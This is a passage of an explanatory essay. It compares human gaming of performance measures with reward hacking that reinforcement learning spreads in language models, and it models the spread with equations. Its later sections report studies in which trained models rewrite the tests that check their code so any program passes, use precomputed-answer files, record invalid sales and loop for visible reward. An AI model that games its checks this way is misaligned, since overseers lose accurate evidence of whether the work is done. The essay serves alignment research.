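Abeler and colleagues tested this and other explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. People exaggerated less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could check it, even though a double-blind procedure protected their identities. In another experiment, people drew from an urn that gave them either a 10% or a 60% chance of a high-paying draw. The share of people who falsely claimed a high-paying draw was almost 30 percentage points higher with the 60% urn, where the claim was less suspicious. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest.

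These results show strong restraint about one kind of gaming, plain lies such as reporting a six after rolling a two. Much gaming requires no lie. The Heinz managers who prepaid for services did buy those services, and a forecaster who links to an unread article hasn't said anything false. If people mainly want to avoid lying and looking like liars, they have less reason to avoid a trick that looks like hard work.

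### Does pay weaken other motives?

Rewards might also weaken the motives that hold people back. Cala and colleagues trace this idea, known as crowding out, to the psychologist Edward Deci's 1971 work. A person who enjoys a task may start to see it as a way to earn money once they are paid for it. If the pay is too small to make up for the lost enjoyment, performance falls.

Even allowing for publication bias, paying people for interesting work probably doesn't generally make them worse at it. An influential 2010 meta-analysis found that incentives slightly reduced performance in interesting tasks. *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?* (Kim, Gerhart and Fang, 2022) added more studies and found that incentives raised performance by 0.58 standard deviations in interesting tasks and 0.52 in uninteresting ones. The essay *Let the evidence speak again!* also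 argues that incentives don't reduce intrinsic motivation.

But performance can improve while people's reasons for working change. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering 212,468 people, found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance. The rewards may have displaced intrinsic motivation, or everyone may have worked harder for the money, which left less room for intrinsic motivation to make a difference.

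The same meta-analysis found that intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality and incentives the better predictor of quantity. Kim and colleagues also found that incentives had a smaller effect on quality. This would matter for gaming, since a score that counts output would reward people for rushing. However, the pattern isn't settled, because Garbers and Konradt found a larger effect for qualitative measures of performance (0.39) than for quantitative ones (0.28).

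All of these reviews examine whether people perform better, but not whether paying for a score makes people more willing to raise it by tricks. The honesty experiments provide indirect evidence on that. They offered money for lying, and larger sums didn't make people noticeably less honest. If money does crowd out honesty, it seems to take longer than one session.

### Years under a measure

At work, people may answer to the same measure for years, with their income or their job at stake. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public elementary schools. They searched for classes where test scores jumped one year and dropped back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers. We would expect this pattern if a teacher had filled in a block of answers after the test. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators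 cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

This is quite different from the honesty experiments, where stakes barely mattered. A teacher whose school faces sanctions may have much more to lose than a student rolling a die for $50. Even so, most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating. The method would miss subtler help, such as a hint during the test, so the true rate of cheating could be considerably higher.

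Gaming is easier to justify when it only involves choosing a date. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied a US federal job-training program. Training agencies could earn awards that depended partly on how many trainees had jobs on the day the agency formally closed their cases. An agency could close a case as soon as the trainee found work, and keep other cases open for a while in the hope that those trainees would find jobs too. Once it had secured the year's award or had no chance of getting it, the agency could close the unsuccessful cases without affecting its award. They found that agencies did time their reports this way, and that doing so made the training less effective.

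Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found something similar among salespeople at a large software company. Their commission rate rose as they sold more within a quarter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate is 5% on the first million dollars and 15% on the second. Two million-dollar deals earn a salesperson $100,000 if they close in different quarters and $200,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson could offer the second customer $100,000 off to sign in the same quarter as the first, and still earn $185,000. The company would lose $100,000 of the price and pay $85,000 more in commission. Larkin estimated that such discounts cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

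The salespeople can do this without lying, and may not even think of it as gaming. Simon described how people who can't connect their decisions to an organization's real goal adopt a smaller goal they can measure. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, he found two groups of administrators who agreed about the purpose of the city's playgrounds but argued constantly over the budget. One group thought of a playground as a green space to maintain, and the other as a place for supervised play. In the same way, a salesperson may come to think the job is to make the quarterly number.

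Researchers tend to look for gaming where they already suspect it, so we can't tell from these studies how common it is in ordinary workplaces. But the studies do show that people will push hard on a measure when they know its rules and have a lot to gain. Sales staff and training agencies exploited the exact details of how their scores were calculated. Hardly anyone in the accountability experiments could have done that.

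### Selection without intent

An institution can also game a measure when few of its members try to. Suppose 1,000 people each report 20 private coin flips, and 40 of them always claim to win, a share consistent with the honesty experiments. An honest person has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning all 20. If a firm promotes the 40 people with the highest scores, it will almost certainly promote only liars, even though 96% of its staff were honest.

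Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model in which nobody even lies. It simulates 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish their positive results. Each laboratory has a certain power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. It also puts a certain amount of effort, e, into avoiding mistakes. Together these determine how often it finds an effect that isn't there:

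false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with many publications founds a new one. The new laboratory copies the methods of the laboratory that founded it, with small random changes.

The model starts with statistical power (W) at 0.8 and effort (e) at 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. One hypothesis in ten is true. At this effort, a laboratory completes about 63 studies in 100 rounds and publishes about 8 positive results, of which 3 are false. If effort falls to 1, the false positive rate rises to 67%, and the laboratory completes 100 studies and publishes 68 positive results, of which 60 are false. Because it publishes almost nine times as much, it is more likely to found new laboratories, and its careless methods spread.

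No scientist in the model wants to cheat or notices what the system rewards. Adding replication studies, with a heavy penalty for laboratories whose results fail to replicate, slowed the decline in the simulations but didn't stop it.

The model is simplified. Real hiring committees sometimes read the papers, and scientists can notice a problem in their field and organize to fix it. But Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed six decades of research on statistical power in the behavioral sciences. The average study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, and this hadn't improved despite repeated warnings. That is at least consistent with a system that rewards publishing more than being right.

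The claim that people put weak pressure on scores may be true of each scientist but not of the profession, because selection through hiring and promotion can push on a measure even when individual scientists don't. Such selection is closer to how training works than anything in the honesty experiments, since training can also spread a habit that no one intended.

### An hour or a career?

Some of the supposed gap between people and models therefore arises because experiments last about an hour, while people outside the laboratory can work under a measure for years. Camerer and Hogarth argue that experiments capture only short-run effects and may understate what incentives do in ordinary life, where people can practice, take classes and ask for advice. They guess that one earlier session in an experiment typically improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the pay, and they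 cite studies in which it had the effect of a twentyfold or even a hundredfold increase.

People who spend years under a measure don't necessarily get more scored attempts than people in a laboratory experiment. A salesperson with a quarterly quota is scored 40 times in ten years, while people in the bug-toxicity experiments received feedback on 250 estimates in a session. A job mainly gives people more time to think about the rules, larger stakes, and colleagues to learn from. A salesperson who works out how to time a deal can explain it to the whole office, but people in laboratory experiments usually work alone.

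What people learn this way may not carry over when the rules change. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which three people bid for something whose value they could only estimate. The winner of such an auction tends to be the person who overestimated the most, and with practice people learned to bid less. When the number of bidders rose to six, they should have bid even less, but they bid more. They had learned what worked with three bidders without understanding why. A company that rewrites its commission plan may likewise set its salespeople back for a while.

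Time also weakens some restraints more than others. People discover more loopholes and raise the score they consider good enough, so experiments probably exaggerate both limits. Reluctance to tell an outright lie seems to last longer. It didn't fade over 50 reports in the honesty experiments, and most Chicago classrooms still showed no clear sign of cheating after years of testing. But the Chicago results suggest that serious consequences can weaken this reluctance.

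Short experiments could explain much of the apparent gap between people and models in gaming that involves no lie, such as padding an explanation or choosing a convenient date. A sales force that has worked under the same commission plan for ten years is a better comparison for a trained model than a student who might win a few dollars in an experiment. But even the sales force gets far less feedback than a model, and selection among people is slow. A careless laboratory may need years to produce successors, while training can adjust a model many times a day.

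The size of the remaining gap is still unknown because none of these studies followed people from their first hour under a flawed score until they knew it well. Camerer and Hogarth suggested experiments in which people return repeatedly and can build up their skills. If the scoring rule had a known flaw, these experiments could also show how quickly gaming develops and whether it spreads faster when people can talk to one another.

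## What does training do with a flaw in the reward?

A trick that earns slightly higher scores can spread during training without anyone intending it, as careless methods do in the model of laboratories. How far it spreads depends on how often the AI model used the trick before training, how much extra reward the trick earns, how long training lasts, and whether the developer penalizes the AI model for changing. With a few simplifications, we can quantify all of these.

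### A small advantage, compounded

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with an honest forecast or with one padded with impressive sources that the model didn't use. Before training, the model gives the padded response with probability p, and that response earns Δ more reward than the honest one.

It's easiest to follow the padded response through its odds, p / (1 − p). In the simplest model of selection, each training step multiplies these odds by the same factor, so their logarithm rises by a constant amount:

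log-odds after t steps = log(p / (1 − p)) + ηΔt

Here η is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. If p is 0.1% and ηΔ is 0.01, each step raises the odds by about 1%, and the odds grow tenfold every 230 steps. Padding reaches about 1% of responses after 230 steps, 9% after 460, 50% after 690, 91% after 920 and 99% after 1,150.

Halving the extra reward doubles the number of steps but doesn't change the end result. How rare a trick is at the start has surprisingly little effect on the number of steps. A trick that starts in one in a million responses takes about 1,380 steps to reach half of all responses, only twice as many as one that starts in one in a thousand.

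### Why rare tricks start slowly

This model is too generous to rare tricks, because it gives every response its full push at every step. Real training learns only from the responses it samples, and a rare response gets few chances. In the plain policy gradient, the basic method behind most RL algorithms, the average push on a response is its probability times its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the model's average. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting habits affect later training, derives this rule for a toy model. With only two responses, it gives

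rise in log-odds per step = ηΔ × p(1 − p)

where p is now the current probability. (There is also a factor of 2, which we can absorb into η.)

When p is 0.1%, the new factor is about 0.001, so padding starts out growing a thousand times more slowly. With ηΔ still at 0.01, padding takes about 101,000 steps to reach 50%, and roughly 90,000 of those are spent getting from 0.1% to 1%. A developer who checked halfway, at about 50,000 steps, would find padding in only one response in 500. Starting out rare now delays a trick much more, since one that starts at 1% needs only about 10,800 steps to reach 50%.

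Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, can strongly reinforce a response that scores only slightly higher than the others. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each one scores above or below the group's average. If seven of eight responses score 0.80 and the padded one scores 0.81, the padded response is 2.65 standard deviations above average, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0.

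If the honest responses differ a lot in quality, an extra 0.01 for padding explains little of the difference in their scores. As training makes the responses equally good, padding may explain most of the difference that remains. A flaw that was harmless early in training can therefore become important later, even if the grader doesn't change.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests similar equations on real training runs. Before RL began, researchers measured how common each behavior was and how much better it scored than the alternatives. They fitted a single learning constant on one completed run. They then used a matching equation for the reward to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual results, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on what the starting model could achieve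 in several attempts. The behavior equation also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These results support the general approach well, although a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

### Tricks the model never tries

RL can't reinforce a behavior that the model never produces. Reflection AI ran into a version of this problem when it wanted its model, Beam, to admit when it didn't know an answer. A correct answer earned 1, an admission of ignorance 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so admitting ignorance was the better choice whenever the model was less than 50% likely to be right. But the starting model hardly ever admitted ignorance, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Researchers first had to train it on examples in which about two thirds of the responses declined to answer.

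They also discarded questions for which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question. For the same reason, GRPO can't reinforce a trick for gaming the reward in a group where no response uses it. If a trick appears in 0.1% of responses, more than 99% of groups of eight won't contain it.

In a large enough run, though, even very rare tricks will appear. A small experiment might consist of 100 updates with 128 responses each, which gives a one-in-a-million trick only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Beam's RL training generated more than 100 million responses, so a trick that rare would appear about 100 times if it was possible on every task.

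Earlier stages of training can also make a trick more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding by Khalifa and colleagues that when about 1% of a model's earlier training demonstrations involved gaming, the model became primed to game its reward during RL.

It is hard to confirm that a model never uses a trick. If 1,000 sampled responses contain no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the starting rate in the padding example. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts gaming from samples taken before RL, therefore gives a small positive probability to any behavior missing from those samples.

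Training can even promote responses that it has never sampled. All of a model's responses depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one response also makes similar ones more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a harmful case called leakage, in which the weight changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor gaming over correct responses. The rule that training can't reinforce what it never samples holds strictly for a lookup table of responses, but only roughly for a neural network.

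### A penalty for changing too much

Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure the distance with KL divergence:

KL divergence = sum over all responses of q(y) × log(q(y) / q₀(y))

Here q(y) is the trained model's probability of giving response y, and q₀(y) is the starting model's. If the two models behave identically, the KL divergence is 0. In the padding example, raising the share of padded responses from 0.1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 2.8, and raising it to 100% gives 6.9.

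In the standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The weight β determines how costly it is to change. For two kinds of response, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

final odds = starting odds × exp(Δ/β)

Suppose that padding again starts at 0.1% and now earns 0.05 more reward. With β at 0.01, the best policy pads about 13% of its responses, which adds 0.0065 to the average reward and 0.0051 to the penalty. Padding half of them would add 0.025 to the reward but 0.028 to the penalty. With β at 0.005, the best policy pads about 96%.

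| Extra reward for padding (Δ) | Final share of padded responses, β = 0.01 | Final share of padded responses, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 96% |
| 0.07 | 52% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The penalty works a bit like a person's decision that a small gain isn't worth the trouble. A trick that starts at 0.1% stays fairly rare until its extra reward reaches about 7β, and beyond that it takes over. But the threshold is soft, so the model will pad a little more than it did before even when the extra reward is small, while a forecaster who thinks that half a point isn't worth ten minutes of hunting for sources will pad nothing.

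Stakes also affect padding under the penalty much more than they seem to affect human honesty. Larger stakes barely changed how much people lied in the honesty experiments, but in the left-hand column, doubling the extra reward from 0.05 to 0.10 raises padding from 13% to 96%. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar weakness in agents that weigh a task against a rule of conduct using fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, the agent becomes almost certain to break the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

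A person's reluctance may also depend on whether a trick is dishonest, but the penalty depends only on how unusual the response was for the starting model. If the starting model already pads 10% of its responses, the best policy at β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05 pads 94% of them instead of 13%. So the penalty offers the least protection against bad habits that the model already had. It also holds back a good response as much as an equally unusual trick. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a method that uses only the policy and the grader's scores can't guarantee less gaming without also making some correct responses less likely.

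These figures all describe the best policy under the objective. A training run that stops early may never reach that policy, so the length of training is another limit.

### When gaming pays no more than honesty

Many graders only pass or fail a response, so a successful trick gets the same reward as a correct answer. For example, Moya and colleagues describe a task in which a model must work out a general rule from labeled examples. Some trained models instead list the label of every example, and the grader accepts this because it checks only whether the labels are right.

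Here Δ is zero, and what happens to the trick depends on the algorithm. Under the KL penalty, the best policy keeps the original ratio of correct answers to accepted tricks. If one in ten accepted responses was a trick before training, one in ten will still be a trick afterward, although the model will give many more accepted responses.

The plain policy gradient instead favors whichever kind of success was more common at the start, because it samples that kind more often and so reinforces it more. Suppose 9% of a model's responses are correct, 1% are tricks that pass, and 90% fail. In an idealized version of Geodesic's model with two kinds of success, where each kind of response has its own adjustable score, tricks shrink from one in ten passing responses to about one in 240 by the time 99% of responses pass. If we swap the starting shares of correct answers and tricks and keep the same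 grader, the correct answers nearly disappear instead.

In a neural network, the balance between the trick and correct answers also depends on how much they have in common. Moya and colleagues derive an exact condition for the trick's share to grow. The condition depends on the sum of the leakage described above, which can be positive or negative, and a second term that grows as the trick becomes more common. A trick can therefore increase its share relative to correct answers even when it receives no more reward than they do, and the increase can then speed up as the trick becomes more common. Their analysis assumes smooth training without random sampling, and the condition can stop holding as the model changes. They also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, because the grader gives the same scores whether or not the accepted responses are correct.

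Tricks usually earn more reward on average, though, because honest attempts sometimes fail. Geodesic gives the example of a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but has a trick that always works. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, and the trick earns 1. If the model starts out equally likely to try either, it learns the trick.

If the trick starts out much rarer, the model learns to work honestly first. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of its first responses are honest attempts, 0.1% use the trick, and the rest fail. The first push toward honest work is almost 80 times as strong as the push toward the trick. But once the model solves everything it can honestly, the trick still earns 0.2 more, and with enough training steps the model comes to use it instead. A model that looks honest after a moderate amount of training may not have learned the trick yet.

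### Habits that come along with high reward

Training can also spread habits that the grader ignores. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens in trained models:

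change in average trait = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The trait score s measures how strongly a response shows a trait. It might be 1 for a forecast that contains a table and 0 for one that doesn't. The relative growth ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. In the simple selection model, responses with higher rewards have a larger ω, so for small steps the covariance of s with ω is about η times the covariance of s with reward.

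The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait itself, as offspring can differ from their parents. For any trait visible in the text, this term is zero, because a forecast with a table still has a table whichever version of the model produces it. The term can matter for traits inside the network, since training may change how the model represents them.

For example, suppose that half of a model's forecasts are good, and that 40% of the good ones contain a table compared with 20% of the poor ones, so tables appear in 30% of all forecasts. A training step then makes each good forecast 10% more likely and each poor one 10% less likely. Tables now appear in 31% of forecasts, even though they have no effect on the grade. If such steps continued until every forecast was good, the share would level off at 40%. Training therefore spreads a habit that merely accompanies good work,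 but not necessarily to every forecast, as it can with a trick that raises the reward.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The questions could come with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D, but the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or training included no hints, changing the hint in the test made almost no difference to the models' answers.

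The hints were less incidental than a fox's ears, because following them was an easy way to score better without doing any arithmetic. The hints were right half the time, while guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Following hints helped the model earn its reward in training but failed when the hints were wrong.

In another experiment, more like the fox example, Soubki and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features associated with high rewards at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with low rewards became weaker. Features unrelated to reward mostly stayed near their starting levels. The changes leveled off after three to five steps, while the model kept getting better at the problems.

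The Price equation matched the measured changes in these features with a correlation of 0.98. The high correlation is partly expected, because the equation is true by definition and the estimates use the model's probabilities after each step. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way of accounting for past changes. To forecast a run, researchers would also need to know how the covariance will change as the model does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

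Beam picked up an unwanted habit of this sort on a much larger scale. Some of its training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The reward was reasonable on those tasks, but afterward Beam also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, where they only delayed the answer. Reflection AI had to add penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

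### Does training exploit any regularity?

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) accepts that optimization can make a rare error common, but notes that gaming doesn't have to follow when a score leaves things out. This is more careful than the claim, sometimes made, that training will exploit any regularity in the reward. Wang and colleagues come close to that claim when they call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a simple score can't capture everything its designers want.

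Noise in the scores partly hides the flaw, but much less in training than among people. Suppose that padding adds 0.05 to a forecast's score on average, while scores for equally good forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A padded forecast then beats an equally good unpadded one only 57% of the time. A forecaster who tried padding five times would have little idea whether it helped. Training can combine the results of far more attempts. After 64 padded responses, and plenty of unpadded ones to compare them with, the average advantage is twice its standard error. If the model initially pads 0.1% of its responses, it will produce 64 padded ones in about 64,000 attempts.

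Chance during training can also give a model habits that earn no extra reward. In some of Geodesic's simulations, two responses earned the same reward and started out equally likely, but different runs came to favor different responses, depending on which came up more in the first few samples. This happened more when each update was large and used only a few samples. Some starting points that would have led to honest behavior under noise-free training led to gaming in some runs, because the model happened to try gaming the reward early.

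Some kinds of selection don't favor the behavior with the highest average reward. Brennan and colleagues imagine many copies of an agent that all face the same conditions. In 80% of generations the environment rewards one action, in the other 20% it rewards another, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If every copy always takes the usually rewarded action, the population dies out the first time that action fails. In the long run, the population grows fastest when 80% of its copies take one action and 20% take the other.

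A trick doesn't need to work every time, because ordinary training doesn't eliminate a habit after one bad batch. Suppose a trick's log-odds rise by 0.01 in 80% of batches and fall by 0.01 in the rest. They rise by 0.006 per batch on average, so the trick will become dominant if training lasts long enough. But many runs are too short for a small flaw to matter. If ηΔ is 0.001 instead of 0.01, even in the simplest selection model, a trick that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.3% after 1,150 steps.

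Training tends to amplify a habit if the model sometimes samples it and responses with the habit get a higher average reward than the alternatives. The advantage must also be large enough to outweigh the penalty and build up before training ends. Shared weights and lucky early samples can spread other habits too, but less predictably.

The range of tasks also matters, because training reinforces a habit that works on every task more often than a trick that works on only one kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is rare at first.

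The update rule keeps favoring higher scores past the point where a satisficing person would stop. A pass-or-fail grader comes closest to setting a limit. Once every sampled response passes, GRPO has no score differences to learn from, so padding a response that would have passed anyway adds no reward. If the grader instead gives marks out of 100, training can keep favoring padded responses long after unpadded ones are good enough for any practical purpose.

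## Does gaming grow as training goes on?

How far a rewarded trick spreads in practice depends on what else earns reward. To find out whether gaming grows with pressure, researchers need to specify what they are increasing, because "more pressure" can mean longer training, more attempts to choose from, larger models or harder tasks, and these don't all have the same effect.

### Putting a number on pressure

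Pressure is easiest to calculate when nobody trains the model at all. In best-of-n sampling, a developer collects n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence between the responses the developer keeps and the model's ordinary ones is

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking every response the model could give from 0 to 1, by the share of other responses it beats. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n responses has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which gives the formula above. The calculation uses only the ranking, so random scores produce exactly as much KL divergence as perfect ones.

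Keeping the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Each further doubling of the number of responses adds about 0.7.

The amount of gaming can differ quite a lot at the same number of nats. In the satisficing example, stopping at the first draft to score 80 is 1.6 nats, nearly as much as keeping the best of 16 drafts. But the forecaster who stops at 80 submits a draft with the grader's rare quirk 1% of the time, compared with 3% for one who keeps the best of 16.

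Training makes comparisons even harder, because it can change things the grader ignores. A model that learns to open every forecast with a phrase it previously used in 0.1% of them has moved by 6.9 nats. That is a larger shift than choosing the best of 1,000 drafts produces, yet the model may not be gaming anything. Raising the share of padded forecasts from 0.1% to 50% is a shift of only 2.8 nats.

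There is no agreed figure for a person. To calculate one, we would need the probability of every page a forecaster might write, with and without the reviewer, and nobody can collect thousands of independent first drafts from the same person. We can get a number for one simple choice by pooling many people. In the honesty experiments, people on average claimed the equivalent of winning 62% of fair coin flips, which is 0.03 nats away from honest reports. The maximum for a single flip is 0.69 nats, which people would reach if they claimed to win every time. It makes little sense to compare this with a model's 5 nats for a whole page of text, so changes in a single behavior remain the better comparison.

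### The curves of 2022

The best-known study of gaming under increasing optimization pressure is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied graders that were models trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used one large grader as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller graders, with best-of-n sampling or with RL, and tracked its scores from both the smaller graders and the large one.

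The measured score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score's gain over the starting model:

best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)

RL: true gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors outweigh that benefit. Both depend on the grader and the optimization method. The table shows the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

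| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Quality here peaks when the highest-scoring response is chosen from about 150, then falls slowly as the number grows. Even the highest-scoring of 60,000 is much better than an unselected response. Some of the gain in measured score may come from exploiting the grader's errors well before the peak, but the real improvement outweighs the damage up to that point.

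RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar true score. With larger graders, the true score rose more before it declined. Penalizing KL divergence didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, so the penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping early. A language model five times larger gained less from the optimization, but its true score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

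These results are quite old, the models were small, and another model's scores stood in for "true quality". Developers today often grade with test suites or known answers, which have different flaws from those of a grader trained to imitate human preferences.

### Before and after training

Recent studies mostly compare a model that has had RL with a similar one that hasn't. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer-service agent could avoid asking angry customers for a rating. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. They tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using RL for reasoning. The second model gamed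 more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

The 32% probably understates the effect of RL, because the starting model in that pair had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two RL-trained models. Across the pairs, gaming rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, perhaps because the RL had involved a lot of coding. Some of the increase reflects greater ability to cheat rather than greater willingness, since the starting models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

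Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, ran 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares its pretraining but then had RL, took them in 13.9%. With the roughly 275 scored runs per model that Thaman describes, this is about two incidents against 38. (The rates for separate kinds of job are harder to trust, since the lowest, 0.4%, would be less than one incident.)

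The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Other companies' models fit the pattern loosely. OpenAI's GPT-4o gamed 0.9% of runs and its reasoning model o3 gamed 11.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also trained with RL, but they didn't game any. Something else in Anthropic's training seems to have outweighed any push toward gaming, at least on these jobs.

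Comparisons like these measure gaming at only two points in training, so we can't tell from them whether it rose steadily, jumped at some stage, or peaked and fell before the developer stopped training.

### Watching a model during training

Gaming can fall for a while and then come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the tests that checked their work, without suggesting it. Both models went through the same three stages, and the pattern held across five repetitions.

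In the first ten or so training steps, many responses rewrote the tests but left in checks that the model's own program failed. These attempts earned little reward, so the models shifted to honest programming. But the problems were fairly hard, and the models solved few of them. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this soon became the dominant behavior. A developer who checked at step 20 would have found gaming in decline and might have concluded that training was eliminating it.

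Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to gaming because honest solutions brought so little reward. When they used easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never went back to gaming. The other model, which solved fewer, did go back. They then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. Both models returned to gaming sooner, and sooner still under a tighter limit. This second test is more convincing because it made honest reward scarcer without changing the problems or the flaw.

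Training can also produce gaming when gaming earns no more reward than honest work. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights in small text-based worlds. Each world had a visible reward, and some also had a hidden score for what the designers actually wanted. One world was a simple version of the well-known boat race. Before RL, the models did badly on both measures, with no gap like the one that appeared later. After RL, the two largest models earned about 22 points of visible reward by moving back and forth over one square, but got almost nothing on the hidden score.

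A much larger model, which Çağatan and Zhao tested without this training, completed proper laps and earned 24 points of visible reward, so the loop earned no more of it than racing did. The trained models apparently settled on the loop because they found it first and never tried a full lap. In another of the worlds, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it.

A habit can even grow from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI built a grader to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The grader happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' responses to train new models, several of which also mentioned creatures excessively.

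We have less evidence about how gaming changes during training in the largest models, because their developers rarely share intermediate versions. Rogero cites two exceptions. In one training run, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. Alibaba's Qwen developers plotted coding scores over the course of training, with and without a block on one kind of cheating.

### A reward that held up

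Reward and quality don't always diverge as training goes on. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. A program set the reward by comparing the new chart's text, layout, style and colors with the original's. The researchers then continued training for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, while GPT-4o judged the charts separately. The reward and GPT-4o's scores rose together, but GPT-4o's average slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500, which could be noise or the start of a decline.

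With a small vision model as the grader instead, the reward quickly rose almost to its maximum while the separate scores stayed low. The task was the same, so the difference came from the grader, not the amount of training.

GPT-4o may have missed some gaming in the longer run. The scores it gave had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings for simple charts but only 0.32 for complex ones, and the benchmark for the longer run includes many complex charts. Still, a detailed comparison with the original chart leaves few ways to score well without drawing a similar one. Likewise, people in the laboratory experiments could hardly raise their accuracy scores without doing the task better.

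### When honest work gets harder

Trained models also game more when honest reward is harder to get. Thaman made a harder version of each job, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 actions instead of 12, and all 13 models gamed more. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 1.2%, which is too small a change to mean much on its own.

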